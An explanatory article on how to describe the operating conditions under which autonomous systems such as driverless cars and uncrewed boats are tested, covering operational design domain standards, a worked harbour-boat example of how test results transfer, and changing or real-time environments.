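# Describing the operating conditions of an autonomous system: domain, environment and other decision-makers

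## Why a test result depends on the conditions of the test

An autonomous system is a machine or program that receives a goal from people and decides how to reach it with little human intervention. Examples include driverless taxis, survey submarines and programs that trade shares at high speed. A system's operating conditions are everything outside it that can affect how well it does its task, including the weather, the layout of the place, the rules in force there, and what other people and machines are doing. Every test takes place under particular operating conditions, and other people can make little use of the result until they know what those conditions were.

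An automated system, like an autonomous one, works without a person at the controls. The two differ mostly in their surroundings. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot in an assembly plant that may work on its own and even intelligently. The paper calls this robot automated because the plant strictly controls what it can encounter, so engineers can predict all of its behaviour, including its decisions. Russell and Norvig (1995) give a similar example in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence. The designer of a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt can assume that the lighting is always the same, that the belt carries only parts of a certain kind, and that the robot has just two possible actions, accept or reject. If somebody leaves a spanner on the belt, the designer's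 predictions no longer hold.

On this view, whether a machine is autonomous depends partly on where it operates. A delivery robot is autonomous on a crowded pavement, but in an empty hall with taped lines on the floor, its maker can predict every turn, so the robot is for practical purposes automated.

Leahy and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universal agreement on what autonomy is. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines it as the ability of a system to achieve goals while operating independently of external control. That definition does not mention the surroundings. The guidebook separately excludes "automatic systems without complex rules", a distinction based on what is inside the machine. Russell and Norvig use the word for the degree to which a system's own experience, rather than its designer's built-in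 knowledge, determines its behaviour. For questions about testing, the definition that includes the surroundings is the most useful.

### Testing, verification and validation

Testing means running a system under chosen conditions and recording what it does. Verification means showing that the system meets its written requirements. Validation means showing that it does the job its users need, in the place where they need it. These definitions of verification and validation follow NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, which uses the phrase "in the intended environment" only in defining validation. Either can be done by testing, analysis, inspection or demonstration. The military phrase "test and evaluation" means running the tests and judging from the results whether the system is fit for its purpose.

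A system can pass verification and fail validation if the people who wrote the requirements assumed the wrong conditions. Good requirements therefore specify the conditions in which they apply. Leahy and colleagues give the example of fewer than one accident per million hours of operation "when driven in daylight conditions on major highways". If the true rate is exactly one accident per million hours, the chance of seeing none in *T* million hours is e^(−T), which falls to 5% at about *T* = 3. So a developer who wants to show through test driving alone, at the usual 95% confidence, that a car meets the requirement needs about three million hours without an accident, all in daylight on major highways. A hundred cars driving twelve hours a day would take almost seven years to accumulate those hours.

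Deaths are much rarer than accidents, so demonstrating a low fatality rate takes even more driving. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) write that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to demonstrate a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers, and that a software change can require new evidence. Developers cannot do all this driving on the road before release, so they do much of their testing in simulators, where conditions differ from those in actual use.

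### The form of a test result

A test result has the form "under conditions C, the system succeeded with frequency *p*". Applying the result to other conditions requires a further argument.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) explain in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that testers collect evidence from a particular specimen of the system, under particular conditions, at sampled points and with chosen measures. This evidence supports a claim about the system in service only to the extent that each of these corresponds to what happens in service, and that correspondence has to be argued for. Richard and colleagues found that this argument was the weak point for the AI agents they studied. An organisation can have clear claims and plenty of test data, and satisfy every procedural requirement, without ever examining whether the data support the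 claims.

In an invented example, a port authority buys an uncrewed boat to inspect its harbour. On each patrol, the boat must follow a route past the quay walls and moorings, photograph them, and return to its berth within two hours. A patrol counts as completed if the boat does all this without a collision or a person taking over. In trials, the boat completed 95 of 100 patrols.

What the authority has learned from the test depends on who else was on the water. The pilot boat, which takes pilots out to arriving ships, is friendly to the inspection boat's task. It follows procedures agreed with the port, announcing its position by radio and giving way at fixed points. Pleasure craft are neutral, since their owners go where they like and ignore the inspection boat. There may also be an adversarial boat, whose owner does not want the port to photograph a certain mooring and tries to draw the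 inspection boat off its route until it runs out of time.

Suppose the inspection boat met only the pilot boat during the trials. The encounters were then nearly all alike, and the most likely causes of the five failures are the inspection boat itself and the weather. The port can expect a success rate of about 95% next month too, but only if the pilots keep to the procedure, because their actions contributed to the success. If a new skipper joins who has never read the agreement, the trials no longer represent the encounters the boat will have.

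Now suppose that the boat met pleasure craft. Eighty of the patrols took place on quiet days and the boat completed 79 of them; twenty took place on busy days and it completed 16. That makes 95 again. In July, however, four days in five are busy, and the expected rate is

0.2 × (79/80) + 0.8 × (16/20) = 0.1975 + 0.64 = 0.8375,

or about 84 patrols in 100. The boat and its software are the same as before. Even 84 is shaky, since only twenty patrols stand behind the figure for busy days, and a standard 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 56% to 94%.

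The completion rate measured in trials is least useful when the other boat is hostile, because its skipper can learn from the trials. Suppose the skipper tries twenty ways of obstructing the inspection boat, five times each. Nineteen never work and one always does, so the inspection boat completes 95 of 100 patrols. The next day the skipper uses the successful method on every patrol, and the completion rate drops to zero. The 95% was a correct record of the trials, but it depended on the skipper still trying methods that didn't work.

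The July calculation has a general form. Let the conditions of use fall into kinds, where kind *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of all use and the system succeeds in it with probability *pᵢ*. The success rate in use is then

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Tests estimate the *p*'s. The *w*'s are facts about the harbour, and the port has to get them from another source, such as its traffic records. If the testers leave out a kind of condition, its *p* could be anything from 0 to 1. Lambertenghi and colleagues write that repeated success "does not resolve conditions omitted from the campaign". Suppose that none of the 100 patrols took place in fog, that the harbour has fog one day in ten, and that the true success rate in clear weather is 95%. The rate in use then lies between 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%, if the boat always fails in fog, and 95.5%, if it never does. A thousand more patrols in clear weather would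 not narrow that ten-point gap.

### Arguments that carry a result further

The most common argument that a test result will hold in use is the statistical one that the test conditions were a fair sample of the conditions of use. A standard confidence interval for 95 successes in 100 patrols extends from about 89% to 98%, but it applies to future patrols in the harbour only if the test patrols were independent random draws from the harbour's ordinary traffic and weather. Russell and Norvig set the same requirement for programs tested in simulators. Measuring an agent (their word for anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them) requires a generator that picks particular environments with certain likelihoods, so that the agent's performance can be averaged over the whole class. They give the example of a chess program designed to beat a single opponent, which may exploit that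 opponent's weaknesses and be no good against anyone else.

Testers often choose situations to provoke failures, so many test campaigns are deliberately unrepresentative. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that such tests do not directly estimate how often the failures would happen in use. They add that tests which share a modelling error are not independent evidence. For example, if a simulator makes every wave too gentle, all of its runs contain that error.

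The same issue arises for tests of language models, where the conditions are the questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, separates two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, and generalised accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy is more uncertain because its estimate also depends on which questions the test's makers happened to pick. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

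A stricter approach is to show that the old and new conditions are equivalent. NASA's *SEH 5.0 Product Realization*, a chapter of the agency's systems engineering handbook, applies this to components that a project reuses from an earlier one. Engineers should not rely on a component's "pedigree" in its original application. They may consider relying on its earlier verification and validation only if the documents show that both were done against equivalent requirements, including environments.

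Engineers can also use their knowledge of how a system works to judge whether a test result applies under other conditions. If the harbour boat navigates by radar alone, daytime trials are decent evidence about its navigation at night (though perhaps not about the pleasure craft, whose owners may behave differently after dark). Engineers often lack this knowledge when a system has learned its behaviour from data. The Department of Defense lists "black box" components among the difficulties of testing autonomous systems because they lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios.

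A long, good record can fail to carry over to different conditions, as a power cut in San Francisco showed. By December 2025, the driverless taxi company Waymo had driven more than 100 million fully autonomous miles. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop and occasionally request a confirmation check before proceeding. On 20 December, nearly a third of the city lost power. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars got past more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed responses added to congestion in some places. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported cars freezing mid-ride across the city, and videos of several standing in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing.

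The company wrote that its procedure had been "effective during smaller outages", which gives both the result and the condition it depended on. The cars could deal with a dark signal, but the smaller outages had not tested them with thousands of dark signals on the same day. This is the company's own diagnosis, written within days of the event, but it fits what people saw in the streets. A list of conditions with the entry "traffic signal: working or dark" would not have recorded how many signals were dark at once, which was the important difference.

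### What a description has to answer

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, says that claims about robots should specify capabilities, operating conditions, costs and human assistance. The harbour boat suggests four things to specify about operating conditions. The first is where the system works, in what weather and light, and under what rules. Engineers have several competing terms for this, including "operational design domain". The second is what changes there, and whether it can change while the system is still deciding what to do. The third is how many features of the place matter to the task and how strongly they affect one another. Even a modest number of features gives more combinations than anyone can test. The fourth is who else is making decisions there, and whether they want the task to succeed, want it to fail, or do not care.

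Much of the language for answering these questions comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook. The 1995 edition sorts environments by five properties: whether the agent's sensors give it access to everything relevant, whether the present state and the agents' actions determine what happens next, whether each episode is independent of earlier ones, whether the environment stays the same while the agent deliberates, and whether the possible percepts and actions are limited in number and clearly distinct. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* adds whether other agents are present and whether the agent or its designer knows the rules by which the environment works, and the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* still has a section on the nature of environments. The harbour is partially observable, multiagent, stochastic (chance plays a part), sequential, dynamic, continuous and, for the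 most part, known. Those labels fit a quiet harbour in March as well as a crowded one in July. Russell and Norvig drew up the list to help designers decide what kind of program a problem calls for. A tester who wants to know whether a result of 95 patrols in 100 will hold up in the summer needs a much more detailed description.

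## Operational domain, operational design domain and operating environment

Makers and regulators of driverless cars have developed the most detailed vocabulary for operating conditions. Its central term is the operational design domain (ODD), which the engineering society SAE International defines in J3016, the standard that also sets out the numbered levels of driving automation. The 2021 edition, quoted in Shakeri (2024), *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, defines an ODD as the conditions in which "a given driving automation system or feature thereof is specifically designed to function". These include limits on weather, place and time of day, and any road or traffic features that must be present or absent.

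The word "designed" makes the ODD a property of the system, so fitting a better camera may expand the ODD even if nothing on the road has changed. The word "feature" matters because one car may have several, such as a motorway mode and a parking mode. ASAM, an association that writes standards for automotive testing and simulation, points out that each feature has exactly one ODD. For example, a motorway mode that works in fair weather by day and by night has a single ODD that includes both day and night.

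The operational domain, by contrast, is the set of real-world conditions that a system may meet in use. When hail falls on a car whose makers assumed there would be none, the car has left its ODD but is still in its operational domain. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), uses "operational domain" for any set of operating conditions, including artificial ones on a test track, "target operational domain" for the conditions in which people expect a system to work, and "current operational domain" for the conditions around the vehicle at this moment. Whether a test result will hold in use is a question about the target operational domain.

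"Operating environment" has no such fixed meaning. The British forerunner of the ISO standard described the ODD as the "operating environment" in which a system can drive safely. The ISO committee kept the sentence but changed the phrase to "operating conditions", and used "operating environment" elsewhere for the vehicle's surroundings. Unless a writer defines it, the phrase is best read as a loose term for the surroundings.

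A scenario adds behaviour to these conditions. An ODD can include a wet two-lane road with cars on it, and a scenario can describe one of those cars pulling out just as the vehicle under test arrives.

### How ISO 34503 sorts the conditions

The ISO standard sorts the attributes of an ODD into three groups. Scenery elements stay in one place: roads, junctions, signs, tunnels, and zones such as schools or ports. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity, which covers radio links. Dynamic elements are things that can move, namely other traffic and the vehicle itself.

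Scenery must have a fixed position, but its state may change. A bridge that opens for ships counts as scenery because it stays in place. A parked car counts as traffic in the British forerunner, PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, which Khastgir (2020) wrote for the British Standards Institution (BSI). Whether something changes during a drive therefore doesn't determine whether it is scenery or a dynamic element.

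Many attributes have subdivisions, and under the ISO rule, including an attribute at a high level includes everything beneath it. Writing "rainfall: yes" therefore admits every kind of rain, which in Khastgir's suggested bands runs from light rain, under 2.5 mm an hour, to a cloudburst of more than 100 mm an hour. If a car can only handle light rain, its maker has to specify the 2.5 mm limit. Khastgir also requires the maker to state the period and area over which the rain is averaged, because the rain falling on the car at a given instant may be much heavier than the average for a minute or for a square on a weather radar.

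Attributes can also depend on each other. In the ISO standard's example, a car might have a top speed of 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in rain. Khastgir notes that a checklist that takes one attribute at a time cannot express this, so he also gives examples in sentences. One describes the Capri project's off-road trial at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. Its ODD allowed space shared with pedestrians, wind of up to 15 metres a second, rain of up to 10 mm an hour, light or moderate snow, and darkness. It allowed cracks in the surface but ruled out potholes, ice and floods. The moving things it allowed were vulnerable road users, animals and others without motors.

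ISO's catalogue still lists the first edition, from August 2023, as the published version. In Britain, BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) turned PAS 1883 into a guide to applying the international standard. It removed the material that the standard had superseded and added examples. The guide's scope also includes extra attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users.

OpenODD is a machine-readable format that ASAM (2025) released as version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025. It provides a common data model that engineers can write as a spreadsheet, as YAML (a plain-text data format) or in a language for describing driving scenarios, and convert between these forms. It can represent the ODD, the operational domain, and the target and current versions of the operational domain. A program can use such a description to check whether a scenario falls inside the ODD, or which scenarios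 no longer do when the maker tightens a limit.

OpenODD does not specify which attributes belong in a description. ASAM's earlier concept paper describes completeness as relative to a chosen list of attributes. Nobody can list every attribute of an open world, but the writer of a description can place every attribute on the list either inside or outside the boundary. A description can thus be complete in this sense and still omit an attribute that later causes a problem.

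### Shakeri's formalisation

Shakeri, an engineer at the German Aerospace Center, argues that what the standards committees call an "ODD taxonomy" is actually a taxonomy of the operational domain. He reasons that an ODD belongs to one vehicle and changes whenever that vehicle's sensors change, so there can be no general ODD taxonomy.

Shakeri is right about nearly all the attributes on their lists, since they could also describe the roads of a county with no driverless vehicles. The exception is the vehicle's own speed, which an empty road does not have. Khastgir makes it an ODD attribute, and Shakeri includes it in his own worked example. The ISO standard also blurs the distinction between an ODD and an operational domain by allowing a city council to write an "ODD" into its specification for a transport service it wants to buy. There may be no vehicle for the ODD to belong to at that stage,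 so the council is really describing a target operational domain.

Shakeri's mathematics starts from attributes. Each attribute *Aᵢ* has a set *Dᵢ* of possible values, and the operational domain is the set of all combinations:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

An ODD specification is a list of statements about the attributes, such as "road type = motorway", "pedestrians present = false" and "speed < 60 km/h". The ODD is the set of combinations of attribute values that make all the statements true. Engineers often confuse the two. In this example, the specification has three statements, but the ODD is infinite because it contains every speed below 60 km/h. These definitions also give an exact meaning to monitoring, the vehicle's check on whether it is still inside its ODD. The vehicle measures the current value of each attribute and tests whether these values make every statement in the specification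 true.

A specification needs a convention for the attributes it omits. Shakeri adopts what he calls the permissive assumption, under which an omitted attribute may take any value. This is convenient for a sensor that works equally well with or without smoke, because the specification need not mention smoke. It is risky for attributes that nobody thought of, such as the number of traffic signals dark at the same time in the San Francisco power cut.

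Calling the full set of combinations the operational domain is a problem because the set contains everything the attributes can express, including combinations that never occur. Every ODD is a subset of it by definition, so a second subset is needed to determine whether a system will meet conditions it was not designed for. Let Ω be the full set, with subsets *T* for the conditions of intended use, *O* for the design domain, and *E* for the conditions covered by tests. The gap *T* \ *O* ("T minus O") then contains the conditions that the system will meet but was not designed for.

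The ISO standard first states that the target domain *T* will often be a superset of the ODD *O*, but two paragraphs later it states that the ODD of any system working in the target domain is expected to be a superset of that domain. The two statements make more sense if the first describes how deployments usually turn out and the second sets a requirement, *T* ⊆ *O*, for any system that is meant to handle everything in the target domain. The standard then allows that either set may contain the other, though in practice often neither does.

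### The harbour boat in three attributes

Describing the inspection boat's conditions by visibility (clear or fog), light (day or night) and traffic (quiet or busy) gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations in Ω. The port wants patrols around the clock, half of them at night. Pleasure craft stay in harbour after dark, so busy nights never occur. In July, traffic is busy on four in five daytime patrols, and one patrol in ten meets fog, whatever the hour or the traffic. The maker designed the boat for clear weather at any hour and in any traffic, and for fog only by day in quiet traffic. All 100 trial patrols took place by day in clear weather.

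| Visibility | Light | Traffic | Share of July patrols | In *O* | In *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Day | Quiet | 9% | Yes | Yes |
| Clear | Day | Busy | 36% | Yes | Yes |
| Clear | Night | Quiet | 45% | Yes | No |
| Fog | Day | Quiet | 1% | Yes | No |
| Fog | Day | Busy | 4% | No | No |
| Fog | Night | Quiet | 5% | No | No |
| Clear | Night | Busy | 0% | Yes | No |
| Fog | Night | Busy | 0% | No | No |

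*T* consists of the first six rows. The gap *T* \ *O* consists of the fifth and sixth, which together make up 9% of patrols. The seventh row is in *O* but not in *T*, so neither set contains the other, and the maker has developed an ability that this port will never use.

The trials cover only the first two rows, or 45% of July's patrols. If the boat's true success rates there equal those in the trials (79 in 80 on quiet days and 16 in 20 on busy ones), these rows contribute

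0.09 × (79/80) + 0.36 × (16/20) ≈ 0.377

to the overall rate. The other 55% could go either way, so the July rate lies anywhere between about 38% and 93%. Section 1's figure of 84% assumed that every patrol resembled the trials in light and weather.

That 55% has two parts, which need different remedies. For 46 points, the maker designed the boat for the conditions but nobody has tested it in them, so the port can order more trials. The remaining 9 points are the gap *T* \ *O*, where more trials may well confirm that the boat fails. There, the port can pay for a better boat, or keep the present one at its berth in those conditions and accept fewer patrols.

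Keeping the boat at its berth works only if the fog arrives before the boat leaves. If fog comes down halfway through a busy day's patrol, the boat moves from the second row to the fifth while under way. The ISO standard therefore calls for monitoring that forecasts an exit from the ODD early enough to act, and for a response such as handing over to a person, running in a reduced mode or bringing the vehicle to a safe condition. It also calls for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, where a system should not start. A test team that draws its scenarios only from the ODD never tests the conditions in *T* \ *O*.

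Two things are missing from the sets. They hold no frequencies, although the July calculation depends on them. Koopman and Fratrik, whose list of ODD factors Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, reproduces, would put expected distributions into the description, so that rare things such as toll booths and police stops appear along with how rare they are. The sets are also blind to any attribute left off the list. A patrol with the hostile skipper on the water and a patrol without him can both be "clear, day, quiet". (PAS 1883's traffic attributes would not separate the two either, since they cover the density, volume, flow and type of traffic, and special vehicles such as ambulances, but not intent.)

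### Other vocabularies

Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, list six inconsistent published definitions of the ODD. One is everything a vehicle can be exposed to on the road, which is closer to *T*. Another is the domain over which a vehicle can operate safely, which is *O*. They instead propose an "operational domain model" for any kind of autonomous system. It covers what the system may have to interact with safely, its working hours and any areas the customer has put off limits.

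The model is one of three parts of what they call the context of safe operation, along with the system's autonomous capabilities and its operating scenarios. They require all three because a condition matters only in relation to what the system can do and is trying to do. To judge how dangerous it is for an airport shuttle to lose its front laser scanner, an analyst needs to know what the shuttle uses the scanner for, who may be in front of the shuttle, and whether it is approaching a pedestrian crossing.

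Their method starts with a sparse description and adds detail only where a safety analysis shows that it matters. They tried it on a robot that carries small packages around an office. The first version of the domain had little more than rooms, corridors, stairs and a lift. The analysis then identified objects that the sensors might miss, so the team added a cardboard box, a chair with five castors, a transparent container and details of the lighting to the model. They then tested the sensors on those objects under different levels, angles and colours of light. No single sensor detected all three objects under every lighting condition.

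This keeps the list shorter than those in the road standards, but makes it depend on the analysts. If they overlook a hazard, they also leave out the attribute behind it, whereas a long standard list would at least have prompted them to consider that attribute. Osborne and Hawkins had tried the approach on only one application, and they call for more.

For ships, IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), a non-mandatory code from the UN's shipping agency, defines the ODD as the range in which a system can operate as intended. Its "operational envelope" describes the capabilities and limitations of the whole ship. In normal operation, the ship stays inside this envelope. If it cannot, it should enter a fallback state that its designers chose beforehand. A ship that is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state is in an "unsafe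 state". The road vocabulary also includes fallback, but the code names the dangerous interval before it, so a tester can measure how long it lasts.

The maritime ODD also differs from the road ODD in that it expressly includes internal events, such as component failure, as well as external factors such as geography and weather. As a result, "outside the ODD" may suggest a failed pump to a ship designer but snow to a car designer.

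China has a separate term for the wider idea, the "operational design condition" (ODC), and a national standard for it, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Intelligent and connected vehicles* (2025). OpenODC, an open-source project that has transcribed the standard, counts 144 elements in seven categories. Five of the categories make up the ODD: roads, infrastructure, surrounding objects, weather and digital information. The ODC adds the state of the driver and passengers and the state of the vehicle, so the ODD keeps its usual sense of conditions outside the vehicle. An annex to the ISO standard also uses "operational design conditions" for an ODD extended to the inside of the vehicle. Under a companion Chinese standard, *GB/T 44721-2024* (2024), whether a system's ODD includes highways or urban roads determines which test standards apply, while the system has to check continuously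 that its ODC holds.

The Chinese standard marks each element in the ODC as allowed or not allowed, and it requires that the driving system can recognise every element continuously. Without this requirement, a maker could rule out standing water even though the car cannot detect it, and the rule would protect nobody. The requirement also excludes conditions that the system cannot sense. For example, the harbour boat's success with the pilot boat depends on whether the skipper has read the agreed procedure, which no sensor on the inspection boat can measure. The description of *T* needs to include such conditions even if they can't go into a list that the machine checks for itself.

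Armed forces use some of these terms differently. In US joint doctrine, the operational environment is the conditions, circumstances and influences that affect how forces can use their capabilities and that bear on the commander's decisions, including enemy forces, allies and civilians as well as terrain and weather. In NATO usage, a "domain" is one of five: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. A hostile skipper who broke into the inspection boat's control software would be acting in cyberspace. The boat itself works in the maritime domain on every patrol, in fog or sunshine, so an "operational domain" in the military sense is far too coarse to describe a test. The abbreviation OE also means operational envelope in the IMO code but operational environment in US military documents.

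### Is a broken sensor part of the domain?

IMO's definition includes a failed component in the ODD, and the Chinese standard includes it in the ODC as part of the vehicle's state. Definitions for road vehicles usually leave such failures out of the ODD, though Khastgir allows an ODD to record reduced vehicle abilities that result from an internal fault. Osborne and Hawkins don't count a fault as part of the surroundings, but they allow it to reduce the domain. When a fault or a change in the weather takes the system outside its normal model, it may continue operating within a "reduced" one, for instance at a lower speed.

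The last approach fits best with the idea of operating conditions as everything outside the system. Suppose the harbour boat's radar fails and the maker allows the boat to continue without it only in clear daylight. The harbour is the same, so *T* does not change, but *O* shrinks to the first two rows of the table, and the gap *T* \ *O* grows from 9% of July's patrols to 55%. One could instead add a fourth attribute, "radar: working or broken", and write a single larger *O* over sixteen combinations. The content would be the same, but a tester would have to remember that the frequency of radar failure comes from the boat's maintenance records and may not change if the boat moves to another harbour.

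Some faults cross the boundary between the environment and the machine. The loss of a satellite signal is an outside condition, which the ISO standard files under connectivity, and a dead receiver is an inside one, but either may leave the boat without a position fix. Salt spray begins outside and ends up on the lens. Osborne and Hawkins recommend monitoring what directly affects safety, such as a blocked lens or a loss of grip, instead of the rain that may have caused it. This is sensible for monitoring because the machine can measure a blocked lens more reliably than it can forecast rain at an exact spot. A test planner still needs to account for rain, since it is the attribute whose frequency at the place of use is known.

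### Is a rule of the road?

Koopman and Fratrik include traffic laws and social norms in their list of ODD factors. The ISO standard covers rules more indirectly, through speed limits, regulatory signs, the side of the road on which traffic drives, and zones with their own regulations. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) uses a German model that sorts driving conditions into six layers, and puts traffic law in the second, along with traffic-control infrastructure. For truck depots, it adds the site's own rules, which a vehicle tested only on public roads has not had to follow.

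The same paper argues that an ODD specification covers where a system may drive but not what it must be able to do there, so a separate list of behaviours is needed. Osborne and Hawkins similarly hold that limits on a system's behaviour belong in its safety requirements. Both positions are compatible with including the law in the domain, because a rule can be both a condition the system operates under and a requirement it must meet. A six-knot limit in a harbour is a condition because it makes other boats slow and their movements easier to predict. If the port raised the limit to twelve knots, the old trials would no longer represent the traffic. The inspection boat's own duty to stay under six knots is a requirement, and a trial can test whether the boat meets it.

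People may not follow the rules. If half the pleasure craft ignore a six-knot speed limit, a description that records only the limit misstates the conditions the autonomous boat will encounter. The planner should record the rule and the observed speeds as separate attributes.

### Is the supervising human?

Khastgir and the ISO standard both exclude the driver and the dispatcher of a driverless vehicle from the ODD, though under both, these people should understand its limits. The Chinese ODC includes the driver's state. The difference matters most for a level 3 car, which drives itself but may require a person to take over. On a dry motorway in daylight, such a car is inside its ODD even if that person is asleep, but it is outside its permitted conditions under an ODC that requires an alert driver.

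The answer depends on where the testers draw the boundary of the system. If a remote operator watches the harbour boat, the testers can test the boat alone or the boat and operator together. If they test the boat alone, the operator is part of its surroundings, and "operator available within ten seconds" is an attribute with values and frequencies. If they test both together, the operator's training and workload are part of the system, as the radar is. Either choice works if the test report states which one the testers made and how many boats each operator was watching. In San Francisco, the cars requested confirmation faster than people could answer, so a trial with one operator per boat would be poor evidence for a fleet in which one operator watches twenty.

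## Static and dynamic surroundings, and detecting that conditions have changed

Engineers use "dynamic" in three senses: the world changes while the system is still deciding what to do, the scene contains things that can move, or the frequencies and rules behind events change over time. The more exact word for the third sense is "non-stationary". A harbour can be dynamic in one sense and static in the others, and each sense creates a different problem for testers.

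Russell and Norvig's textbook calls an environment dynamic if it can change while the agent is deliberating. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise for agents built on language models. In a synchronous environment, the world changes only when the agent acts. In a real-time environment, the world updates at a fixed interval, whether or not the agent has an action ready. If the interval is long enough for the agent always to finish in time, the environment is in effect synchronous. Whether surroundings are static in this sense therefore depends partly on how fast the system is. A pleasure craft doing six knots covers about 12 metres in four seconds. If the harbour boat takes four seconds to replan, it has to allow for that movement, but if it takes a hundredth of a second, the craft moves only about 3 centimetres and the boat can ignore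 it.

The dynamic elements of ISO 34503 are things that can move. The fourth layer of the German six-layer model of traffic also consists of things that can move, including parked vehicles and pedestrians standing still. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) extended the model from motorways to towns. In this model, a tree growing beside the road belongs to the layer for roadside structures, a falling tree is a dynamic object, and a tree lying across the road is a temporary modification. There is no settled limit on how long a "temporary" modification can last. Scholtes and colleagues found thresholds of one day, three months and 180 days in earlier work and German regulations, and recommend deciding case by case.

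Non-stationarity needs some notation. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that state *s* turns into state *s′* when the system takes action *a*. In stationary surroundings this rule is the same at all times. In non-stationary surroundings it needs a date:

P(s′ | s, a) becomes P_t(s′ | s, a)

*Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) describes decision processes in which the probability of moving from state *s* to state *s′* after action *a* can change over time. In the harbour, *s* might be "pleasure craft crossing ahead", *a* "hold course" and *s′* "the craft gives way". If the probability that the craft gives way is 0.7 in May but 0.5 in July, when novices hire boats, the same encounter has become more dangerous. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement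 Learning* (2025) points out that the best action may change too, for example from holding course in May to slowing down in July.

A fuller description of the state can sometimes make the date unnecessary. If *s* records whether a novice is steering, a single rule may cover both months. Lecarpentier and Rachelson note that adding time itself to the state makes any such process formally stationary. This doesn't help a tester much when each moment comes only once, because nobody can choose which times to explore. For example, the port can't run trials in next year's July before it arrives.

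### A parked car, a tide, a summer season and a new law

| Case | Changes during deliberation? | Can move? | Does the rule change over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car | Only if it pulls out | Yes | No |
| Tide | Depends on the decision | Not an object in the scene | Only if the description omits the water level |
| Seasonal traffic | No | The vessels can | Yes, and the change recurs |
| New traffic law | No | No | Yes, from a known date |

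The parked car matters to a tester because it may pull out. Two scenarios can have the same scenery but test different abilities if the car stays parked in one and pulls out in the other.

Suppose the harbour's tide rises four metres in six hours, or about a centimetre a minute. A decision about avoiding a collision takes seconds, so the water level is static for that purpose. Over a two-hour patrol the level changes by more than a metre on average, which may open or close a shallow route, so the route planner has to treat it as dynamic. If the description includes the height of the tide and whether it is rising, the planner can use the same rule for choosing routes all day. Without them, the same route can succeed in the morning and fail in the afternoon with no difference in the recorded conditions.

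Seasonal traffic may change only how often each kind of condition occurs. The port can then keep its old results and replace the shares *wᵢ* in the formula for the success rate, as in the July calculation for busy days. If summer skippers also behave differently, the success rates *pᵢ* change as well, and the port needs new trials.

Reweighting cannot help with a new traffic law, since no earlier trial took place under it. In the six-layer model, Scholtes and colleagues assume that the German road traffic act and an international convention fix what signs and markings mean, so the layers don't describe those meanings. A new law could therefore change what a sign requires without changing any layer. Shinde and colleagues' version has a place for traffic law, so it would record the change. Drivers' behaviour may also change abruptly on the day the law takes effect and then drift for months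 as they adapt.

### Testing against the clock

If the world changes while an agent is deciding, a correct decision can arrive too late, so a test must also measure timing. For *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three games that advance at a fixed rate. They measured time in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model generates, and gave the agents between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens per step. An agent that had no action ready kept going in the same direction or stood idle, depending on the game.

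An agent that reasoned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 under the lightest time pressure and 0.05 under the heaviest. In one game it steered a snake into a wall because it was following a plan made for a position the snake had already left. An agent with a strict limit on its reasoning coped with heavier time pressure, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. When Wen and colleagues ran a fast and a slow reasoner side by side, the score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 as time pressure rose.

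Training in an environment that pauses while the agent reasons can produce the same weakness. Schneider and colleagues trained a small language model on synchronous versions of two games, and it lost at least 97% of its reward under high time pressure. In Snake, with 50 tokens per update, it scored 0.02 on the kinds of task it had trained on. The same starting model scored 0.85 after training in which the clock kept running, new observations arrived while it was reasoning, and the pace increased gradually. Larger and newer models may well cope better with these games, but both agents began as the same model, so the gap comes from how they were trained.

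A simulator that pauses while the software computes therefore measures the quality of decisions but not whether they come in time. Counting tokens makes results comparable across computers, but the port needs to know the delay in seconds on the computer the boat will carry.

### Repeating a run

Moving objects make a trial hard to repeat. The inspection boat can leave the same berth at the same hour on two consecutive days and meet different traffic. If it fails on Monday and succeeds on Tuesday after a software update, the change in traffic may explain the success rather than the update.

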